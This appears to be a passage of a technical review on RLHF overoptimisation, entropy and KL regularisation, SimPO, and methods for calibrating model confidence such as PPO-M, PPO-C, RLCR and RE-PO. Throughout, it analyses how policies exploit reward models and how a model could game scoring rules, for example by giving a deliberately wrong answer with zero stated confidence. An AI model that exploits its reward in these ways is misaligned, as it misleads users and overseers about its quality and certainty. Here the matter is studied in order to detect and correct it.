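Overoptimisation looked different in the two sets of experiments. With plain PPO, the collapsed policy wrote uniformly longer answers with lower perplexity, meaning it had become more certain of each token. In the runs with a bonus, the overoptimised policies became less certain. A policy can exploit a reward model by repeating one pattern that scores well or by producing text that the reward model cannot score reliably. An entropy bonus discourages the first kind of exploitation but encourages the second. A developer who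 monitors only entropy could therefore mistake the second kind for healthy exploration.

### Why SimPO works with the same objective

SimPO, a method for training on a fixed set of comparisons, does well without a reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün derive it from the same objective that failed in their experiments. The exact solution to that objective gives r = α log π* + α log Z. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels Z, which is the same for both answers:

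$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi^*(y_1\mid x) - \alpha\log\pi^*(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

A developer can therefore train the policy directly on comparisons, with no reward model. SimPO does this after two changes. It divides each log-probability by the answer's length, and it subtracts a margin γ:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

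Without those changes, this is Slocum and colleagues' loss with the anchor's weight set to zero.

SimPO's changes improve performance, but the best policy no longer matches how often people prefer each answer. For example, if people split 80/20 between two answers, with α = 1 and no division by length, the best policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 80% without a margin and about 90% with a margin of 1. SimPO's success is therefore not evidence that maximum-entropy training produces calibrated probabilities.

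SimPO stays stable, probably mainly because the policy never learns from its own answers. Every answer in the loss comes from the dataset, so the policy isn't rewarded for inventing text that a reward model overrates. A pair also has little effect on training once the policy separates the two answers by clearly more than the margin. During reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy keeps producing new answers, and a reward model scores all of them.

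Çağatan and Akgün add that the margin partly replaces the reference policy. In DPO, the reference policy's log-odds between the two answers act as a margin that varies from pair to pair. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the batch averages of those log-odds stayed within a narrow range, so a constant could replace them. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, also reads SimPO as DPO with a constant margin. Cho suspects that much of DPO's success comes from luck, careful tuning and early stopping, and the same doubt could apply to SimPO.

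A theorem described in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) seems to point the other way, since it implies that training on fixed comparisons should be more fragile than training on newly generated answers. According to the theorem, methods that train on fixed comparisons need data on every answer that any policy might give, while methods that generate their own answers need to cover only what the best policy would say. However, this advantage depends on reliable feedback about the new answers, and a fixed reward model is least reliable on answers that its training data did not cover.

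SimPO can also overoptimise. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with it on the same summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where DPO works well, SimPO overoptimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made it worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it performed strongly. Reinforcement learning with the bonus showed a similar pattern on the same model, failing at 10⁻⁶ and remaining stable at 10⁻⁷. So for the smallest model, small updates explain much of the difference between success and failure in both settings. Small updates are not always necessary, since one published SimPO recipe for Llama 3 uses a higher learning rate than DPO.

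### How much protection a KL penalty gives

A KL penalty works only within a range of weights. When Ouyang and colleagues varied the weight for InstructGPT, people rated the answers highest at about 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports that a weight of 0.05 was critical to stability, whereas Bai and colleagues had used 0.001 and seen little effect. These weights are not directly comparable, because the rewards may have been on different scales.

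Coste and colleagues tested the KL penalty using the gold-model method and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In half of their experiments, they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons. With a single reward model trained on these noisy labels, only a KL weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation. It did so mostly by limiting how much the policy learned, and it clearly lowered the final gold score.

Training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds gave better results. One version of the reward used the lowest of the five scores, and another used their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Each version prevented overoptimisation with a KL weight of only 0.01, without notably reducing performance. Simply averaging the five scores was less reliable, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the average.

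Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, gave similar results. It doesn't train a policy, so learning rates and entropy bonuses can't affect it. With noisy labels and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the averaged score led to overoptimisation, but the lowest score and the penalised average did not. All three improved the final gold score, by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones.

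The 25% error rate is probably too high. Coste and colleagues took it from the rate at which annotators disagree, but if annotators make mistakes independently, that rate implies at most about 15% wrong labels. The errors in their labels were also random. If the labels were biased instead, five models trained on them would tend to share the bias, so the lowest of their scores would still be too high.

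Even a KL weight of 0.2 is far from preference matching. Suppose mislabeling turns a gold preference of 80/20 into 65/35, and the proxy learns the Bradley–Terry reward gap for 65/35. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the trained policy still gives the favoured answer a 96% probability. A KL penalty strong enough to reduce quality can therefore still leave the policy more certain than people are.

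Whether any KL weight β is enough depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies an answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the chance that the reference policy writes an answer overrated by at least M falls as e⁻ᴹ. If β is above 1, this chance falls faster than the exponential factor grows, so badly overrated answers stay rare. If the chance falls only as 1/M², the exponential factor grows faster than the chance falls at every β, and the policy concentrates on the answers with the largest errors. Real models have a limited number of answers and bounded scores, so nothing becomes infinite, but a few extreme errors could still dominate training.

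Chi-squared regularisation penalises such answers much more heavily. It averages (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's answers, so it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities rather than its logarithm. If a policy moves 1% of its probability to an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million, the Kullback–Leibler divergence rises by only about 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence rises by about 100. Audrey Huang and others used this regularisation in χPO, a variant of DPO with proven guarantees against overoptimisation. Çağatan and Akgün tried χPO but could not reproduce the published results.

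### Varying label noise and the entropy weight together

An experiment could directly test whether the bonus helps with noisy preferences by varying the error rate and the entropy weight together, then comparing the policy's probabilities with people's error-free preferences. No such experiment seems to have appeared, at least since mid-2025.

Several studies cover part of this test. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of training pairs and gives every method the same corrupted data, but it has no entropy weight. The original labels also contain mistakes, because they come from imperfect ratings. If 10% were already wrong, swapping 20% of the pairs at random would make 26% wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) varies the noise from 0 to 50% for DPO and two related methods, also without an entropy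 weight. Part of that study uses a simple trained classifier as the true reward, which provides a clean standard that ordinary preference data lack. Jin and colleagues did vary the entropy weight, but on problems whose answers a program could check.

Coste and colleagues come closest to testing this, with two noise levels and several KL weights. With a single reward model, a KL weight of 0.01 gave the best final score both with and without noise. When they averaged five reward models, the best weight rose from 0.01 without noise to 0.1 with it. But they measured quality rather than calibration, and changing the KL weight changes both the entropy bonus and the anchor to the reference policy.

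Theory makes a prediction that such an experiment could test. For an 80/20 preference with plenty of data and no anchor, these are the entropy weights that would restore the original split:

| Share of labels flipped at random | Share of labels for the preferred answer | Entropy weight that restores 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.35 |

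The entropy bonus should be smaller when preferences are noisier, but the KL penalty may need to be heavier as the reward model gets worse, to protect against exploitation. Ordinary RLHF sets α = β, so a developer who raises β to guard against a noisy reward model also raises the bonus, which moves the policy further from the split people would have chosen if they had judged carefully. Varying α and β separately at each noise rate would show how serious this conflict is in practice.

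## Overconfidence that an entropy bonus does not reach

An entropy bonus acts on the probabilities of token strings, but much overconfidence is in the claim that many different strings express, in a statement such as "I am 95% sure", or in a reward learned from mistaken labels. Researchers have developed separate corrections for these cases, and most of these corrections need some information about which answers are right.

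### One claim in many wordings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model has 100 equally likely ways of saying Sydney. Its whole-answer entropy is 4.61 nats, but every answer makes the same false claim. A second model has one sentence naming Sydney and one naming Canberra, each with probability one half. Its entropy is only 0.69 nats, although it is undecided between the two cities.

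Entropy over meanings, also called semantic entropy, tells these models apart. To estimate it, a researcher samples several answers to the same question, groups those that make the same claim, and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. The result is zero for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, credit the measure to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023). If M is the meaning of an answer y, whole-answer entropy splits into two parts:

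$$H(y) = H(M) + H(y\mid M)$$

A policy's entropy combines uncertainty about the claim with variety in wording. An entropy bonus rewards both equally, and wording can usually vary more. Suppose a reward model scores "Sydney" one unit above "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, and each claim has 100 equally good wordings. With a bonus weight of α = 0.5, the best policy has about 5.0 nats of entropy, of which 4.6 come from wording and 0.4 from the claim. It still answers "Sydney" 88% of the time.

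This may explain why a larger entropy weight improved calibration in Slocum and colleagues' test, where the answers were single letters and so could not vary in wording.

A model that always makes the same mistake has zero entropy over meanings, so low entropy does not show that a model is right. Measuring this entropy also requires several answers to each question.

### Near-certain answers after reasoning

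When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final answer may contain almost no information about how uncertain the model is. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, studied multiple-choice questions and content moderation, where the last token is a decision such as "B" or "unsafe". They sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models. Depending on the model and the task, the decision token had a probability above 99% in about 95% to nearly 100% of the samples.

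They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different answer. The model changed its decision in at least 92% of cases and gave the new decision near-certain probability too. The last token therefore mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning. Damani and colleagues saw the same problem when they measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens.

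An entropy bonus has little effect on a token whose probability is already close to 1. If there are two options and one has a probability of 99.9%, a bonus with weight α pushes the log-odds towards an even split with a strength of only 0.007α. A cross-entropy loss with an even split as its target pushes about 72 times as hard at the same weight.

For this reason, Yaldiz and colleagues train the reasoning with GRPO but the decision token with cross-entropy. The target puts full probability on the chosen option if the decision was correct, and splits it evenly over all the options if it was wrong. Suppose there are two options, the first is right with probability p, and the model chooses it with probability m. The average target for the first option is then (p + m)/2, so training settles at m = p, the calibrated value. This does not hold with more options. For example, if one of five options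 is right 80% of the time and the others 5% each, training settles at 54% for the leading option.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, this method had a lower expected calibration error on CommonsenseQA than ordinary GRPO (0.106 versus 0.148), but also lower accuracy (82.4% versus 83.8%). On OpenBookQA, which was not in the training data, it reduced the error from 0.049 to 0.018 and raised accuracy slightly. The method requires correct answers for training and a fixed list of options.

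### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Reward models can also raise the confidence that a model states in writing. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while the same models before preference training used more of the scale.

To find out why, the researchers attached random confidence ratings to about 3,000 pairs of good and bad answers. High ratings ranged from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. One reward model, ArmoRM, gave these results:

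| Comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Good answer scores above bad answer, no ratings | 92% |
| Good answer scores higher with a high rating than with a low one | 97% |
| Bad answer scores higher with a high rating than with a low one | 87% |
| Good answer with a low rating scores above bad answer with a high one | 41% |

A good answer with a high rating may deserve a better score, but it is a mistake to score a bad answer higher because it has a high rating. This bias was weaker in Tulu 2, a DPO-trained model. In 59% of pairs, it scored the bad answer higher when the rating was high.

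An entropy bonus could make this kind of overconfidence worse. Suppose a model is right 78% of the time, and the reward is 1.39 higher for a rating of 9 than for a rating of 3, whether or not the answer is right. Without a bonus, the model always states 9, and its calibration error is 0.12. At α = 1, it states 9 at random 80% of the time and 3 otherwise. The average rating now matches the accuracy, but the calibration error rises to 0.19 because answers with either rating are right 78% of the time, rather than the 90% or 30% that the ratings imply.

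### PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers take pairs with a clear difference in quality, add a prompt that asks for a confidence rating, and make a high-rated and a low-rated copy of each answer. They then fine-tune an existing reward model R with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_w,\text{high}) - R(y_w,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(y_l,\text{low}) - R(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

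The corrected reward model, which PPO then uses, rewards high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. For the Llama3-8B reward model, the share of rejected answers that scored higher with a high confidence rating fell from 94% to 38%, while accuracy on answer pairs without ratings hardly changed.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training program uses it. The program removes the confidence rating from the answer and scores what remains, which gives r̂. It compares that score with a running average of recent scores, r̄. With the rating rescaled to s, between 0 and 1, the final reward is

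$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. With no confidence, an answer earns 1 whether it scores 3 or 0. With full confidence, it earns 5 if it scores 3 and −1 if it scores 0.

The table shows calibration errors averaged over six sets of questions. "Confidence questions" means that PPO training included prompts asking for a rating but kept the original reward model.

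| Model and prompt | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with confidence questions | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct answer | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama3-8B, reasoning first | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B, direct answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B, reasoning first | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

PPO-M had lower calibration error than plain PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, and PPO-C did in all 24, with similar accuracy. The Llama3-8B results also support the proposed cause, because asking for confidence ratings while keeping the biased reward model made calibration worse.

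In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B, plain PPO reduced calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, although they write that it worsens calibration. On grade-school mathematics with reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so the answers it habitually gave with high confidence were wrong less often.

Neither remedy trains a model to state intermediate probabilities. In PPO-C, the reward is linear in s, so the best rating is 10 when the expected score is above average and 0 when it is below. A rating of 0 gets exactly the running average as its reward, however bad the answer is. PPO-M only trains the reward model to distinguish high ratings from low ones. Both methods also use preference as a stand-in for correctness, so they encourage high confidence in a false answer if people prefer it.

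The researchers also added the PPO-M loss to DPO. On Mistral-7B with reasoning, ordinary DPO on the same extra data lowered the average error from 0.33 to 0.24, and adding the loss lowered it to 0.18. The loss therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement.

### Paying for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. Damani and colleagues build one into the reward in a method called RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and a program checks the answer. With a = 1 for a correct answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

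$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.43 if it states 95%.

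Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one brings the problem back. The logarithmic score penalizes uncertainty so heavily that a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

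The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
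| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Changing the reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-trained model to do this analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09. RLCR's calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers.

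RLCR does not require a spread-out policy. A model that always gives the same answer and states 60% confidence has no entropy over claims, but it is well calibrated if such answers are right 60% of the time. The same approach could work for differences in taste. A model could always suggest coffee and add that about 80% of people prefer it, instead of suggesting tea a fifth of the time.

### When noisy judges decide what is correct

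If people's labels replace the program that checks answers, the best stated confidence becomes the probability that a label approves the answer. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, an answer that is right 95% of the time is approved 77% of the time, so the model learns to state 77%. An answer that is right only 10% of the time is approved 26% of the time, so the model learns to overstate its confidence at 26%.

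If the flip rate e is known, label noise can be corrected exactly. Since a² = a, the RLCR reward simplifies to 2qa − q², and replacing the noisy label ã with (ã − e)/(1 − 2e) restores the original expected reward. At e = 0.2, approval counts as 1.33 and disapproval as −0.33. The correction makes individual rewards more variable, and it cannot remove a bias that raters share. If raters approve a false answer 58% of the time because of its confident tone, the scoring rule gives the highest expected reward for stating 58% confidence.

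Judges also must not see the stated confidence. Suppose 70% of them would approve an answer with no stated confidence, and every ten percentage points of confidence raise approval by one point. The expected reward for stating confidence q is then 2q(0.7 + 0.1q) − q², which is highest at q = 87.5%. Honest confidence no longer earns the highest reward, because the stated confidence changes the approval it is supposed to predict. PPO-C removes the confidence rating before scoring, which would prevent this.

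### Correcting the labels

Other methods correct the preference labels without asking the model to state its confidence. Label smoothing assumes that a fraction e of labels is wrong, so it gives weight 1 − e to the recorded preference and e to the opposite one. This limits how large a reward gap a single label can produce, but it does not undo random flips. If 80% of true preferences favor one response and 20% of labels are flipped at random, 68% of the recorded labels favor that response. Smoothing with e = 0.2 lowers the learned preference further, to 61%.

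*Provably Robust DPO* subtracts the opposite preference instead:

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w \succ y_l) - e\,L(y_l \succ y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here L is the ordinary DPO loss for the preference in brackets. Averaged over random flips, the formula equals the loss on clean labels. In the example, the learned preference is (0.68 − 0.20)/0.60 = 80%, the true value. The proof's error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), so at e = 0.2, reaching the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

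The formula requires a known flip rate that is below one half and the same for every pair. In practice, developers choose the rate by testing several values on held-out data. In the example, an assumed rate of 10% gives a preference of 72.5%, and 30% gives 95%.

The correction makes the policy more certain because it restores the reward gaps that random flips shrink. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that treats both answers equally, the policy's probability for the preferred answer rises from 99.95% to 99.9999%. The corrected loss is also risky for pairs with only one label because it keeps falling without limit as the gap grows, while the ordinary loss levels off.

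Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a later version of their work on collective preferences, estimate the reliability of labels during training. Let η be an annotator's estimated reliability and p the model's current probability for the recorded preference. The probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\eta}{p\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training gives a weight of w to the recorded preference and 1 − w to the opposite one. It then moves η towards the average w across that annotator's labels. With η = 0.9, a label that the model gives a 5% probability has w = 0.32, so training favours the opposite preference.

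This can erase real disagreement. If people split 80/20 between coffee and tea and η stays at 0.9, the learned preference for coffee settles at 87.5%, because the method treats some of the votes for tea as errors. The proof that the method finds the true reliabilities assumes the model is already perfectly calibrated to people's preferences.

The researchers measured answer quality rather than calibration. In length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, the methods compare as follows:

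| Starting model | DPO | Label smoothing | Flip-rate correction | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 44.1% |

RE-PO also gained three to four points on MultiPref, whose training data come from 227 identified annotators. But most of the gain on Mistral-7B depended on setting the initial reliability to 0.9, which gave 35.5%, while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 all gave about 31%.

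### Penalising confident errors

Reinforcement learning can also make some wrong answers more likely, for example when faulty reasoning happens to reach a correct result during training. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, penalise such answers more heavily. For each wrong answer, they calculate c, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. At the default strength, they multiply GRPO's penalty by

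$$1 + \log(1+e^c)$$

The factor is 3.13 at c = 2, 1.69 at c = 0 and 1.05 at c = −3. Correct answers keep their usual advantage.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the share of MATH-500 problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts from 91.3% to 94.3%. Accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 73.4% to 74.2%, within the margin of error. Entropy also fell more slowly early in training. These results show that the policy kept more ways of solving problems, but not that its probabilities became calibrated. Here, an error is overconfident if it has become more likely than under the reference policy, even if it is still rare.

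In practice, Xu and colleagues divide c by the number of tokens, so the penalty differs little between errors. If a 500-token answer has become e⁵⁰ times as likely, its penalty factor is 1.74, compared with 1.69 for an unchanged answer. Part of the benefit may therefore come from penalising all errors more. A version that adds no extra penalty to errors that have not become more likely reached 93.1%, so targeting the errors that have become more likely probably helps too. With noisy preference labels, the extra penalty would also fall on good answers that the policy favours but a label wrongly rejects.

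### Rewarding certainty

Some researchers reward low entropy, the opposite of an entropy bonus. According to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues were the first to study this in training after the initial text-prediction stage. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training this way, without any correct answers, improved results on mathematics and science questions across several model families. The largest gains were in mathematics models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may not reflect better reasoning.

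Making a model more certain can raise its accuracy when its most likely answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives one answer to each question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The more likely answer is right on 70% of questions, and the other is right on the remaining 30%. Sampling gives an accuracy of 54% and a calibration error of 0.10. If training makes the model always give its more likely answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the calibration error triples to 0.30 because the model now assigns that answer a probability of 100%.

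*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* lists overconfidence as a potential pitfall and addresses it with tests on many datasets and models. Such tests can show that accuracy improves widely, but not that the added confidence is justified. Jin and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their run with a negative entropy weight made the model's probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

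### How these methods compare with the bonus

| Method | Information it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | A suitable weight α | Spreads probability over strings of tokens |
| PPO-M | Comparisons with a clear difference in quality | Ties stated confidence to preference |
| PPO-C | A reward model that ranks answers well | Ties stated confidence to the reward score |
| RLCR | A way to check answers | Ties stated confidence to the chance of being right |
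| Decision-token loss | Correct answers and a fixed list of options | Lowers the probability of wrong final decisions |
| Penalty for confident errors | A way to check answers, and a reference policy | Makes reinforced mistakes less likely |
| Flip-rate correction | The rate of random label errors | Restores reward gaps and so raises confidence |
| RE-PO | A model that already predicts preferences fairly well | Discounts labels that look mistaken |
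| Entropy minimisation | No labels | Raises confidence in answers the model already favours |

The entropy bonus needs less information than most of these methods, but it cannot make a model less confident in its errors than in its correct answers. None of the methods records how many labels support a reward. POWER and estimates of reward-model uncertainty address that problem.

Adding an entropy bonus to RLCR's reward, which includes a scoring rule, also makes the model's stated confidence less reliable. If the model can state any confidence between 0 and 1, the bonus spreads its statements around the honest value with a standard deviation of about √(α/2). At α = 0.1, that is 22 percentage points, so a model with a 50% chance of being right would often state 30% or 70%. At α = 0.01, the spread is still 7 points. A developer who wants both varied answers and reliable statements of confidence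 would therefore have to exclude the tokens that state the confidence from the bonus.
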